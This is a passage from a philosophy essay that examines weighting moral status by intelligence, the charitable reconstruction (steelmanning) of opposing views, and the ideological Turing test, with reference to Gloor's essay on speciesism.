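| Cow | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Adult with a severe intellectual disability | 40 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Average adult | 100 | 1 | 1 |
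| Genius | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Alien | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

The curve solves the problem of Einstein and the aliens, but it makes the problem of the newborn much worse. Caplan also suggested that proportional weights might be enough, because cows are so far below us that they can't follow even a simple logical argument, but a newborn can't follow one either.

A better version would stop weighting everyone's interests by intelligence. Someone could say that understanding the world is good in itself, and that a being who can make plans usually has more to lose by dying, but that pain matters just as much in a being who can't plan. They could add that they care about other things too, and don't want as much intelligence as possible. Someone could really believe this. Suppose people are equally happy, free and fond of each other in two futures, but in the second no one understands how stars form. A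 person who prefers the first, and would give up a little happiness for it, values understanding for its own sake.

This version also deals fairly well with infants, because it gives their pain full weight without a special exception. It doesn't explain why killing an infant is wrong, but the speaker has other values and can appeal to the life the infant would miss.

Someone can value a thing without wanting as much of it as possible, and saying so isn't just a way to avoid objections. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that betraying one friend to make several new ones doesn't show how much you value friendship. Similarly, a teacher can value intelligence by helping her pupils think, without wanting to fill the solar system with thinkers. If her utility function levels off once there is enough intelligence, Dai's problem with values that scale doesn't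 arise either.

But a view about intelligence can become a view about something else if its defender adds enough conditions. Suppose the defender adds that the intelligent minds must also be conscious, kind and happy. We can test whether the defender still values intelligence by offering a choice between two groups of minds that are equally conscious, kind and happy, one of them much more intelligent. If the defender has no preference in this or any similar case, the added conditions have replaced the original value.

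The reasons someone gives for defending a value can also show what they care about, as they did for the admirer of complexity in *Fake Utility Functions*. For example, someone who defends intelligence only by listing the diseases it could cure values health.

The charitable version loses some of the original's appeal. A hospital could use "intelligence is what matters" to decide which patient to treat first, though the decision would be terrible. The charitable version would give the hospital little guidance, because it leaves most of the relevant values unstated.

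### When steelmanning goes wrong

One reader of Gloor's essay tried to steelman the other side, though not necessarily as their own belief, by suggesting that the ability to form long-term memories might be what matters. A person who repeatedly chose torture with suppressed memory would remember pressing the button but not the torture, and might see no reason to stop. This is an interesting idea but a poor defence of favouring humans. Dogs can remember people for years, whereas Henry Molaison, who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could hardly form new memories of events for the rest of his life. The reader had replaced the original view with one that would protect the dog but not Molaison.

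Rob Bensinger argued in 2022 that steelmanning is useful for fewer purposes than people think. It can help someone find a good argument, but it is a bad way to learn what another person believes, because the version a critic finds strongest may not be the one the person holds. In 2011, Caplan had proposed a different exercise, the *ideological Turing test*, in which people try to explain an opponent's view so well that others can't tell them from a real supporter. To pass, they need to give the opponent's actual reasons, including the bad ones.

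Charity can even lead critics to deny that anyone holds a view. One reader told Gloor that speciesism had always seemed like a straw man, since it was hard to see how a scientifically minded person could think species mattered in itself. Kagan is similarly charitable when he claims that most people really care about personhood. The experiments with Atlans and clever apes later suggested that many people do care about species, so a critic who credited them with a better reason would have been arguing against a view they didn't hold.

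Gloor's own essay shows how hard it is to pick an opponent's strongest argument. He considered discussing infants' potential to become rational adults, but left it out, partly because the essay was already long. He also thought the argument was weak, and didn't want to seem to be criticizing only weak ones. Readers raised it anyway, and one called his conclusion "very impatient" without it. If he had asked a few people who disagreed with him before publishing, he would probably have learned that they wanted him to answer this argument most.
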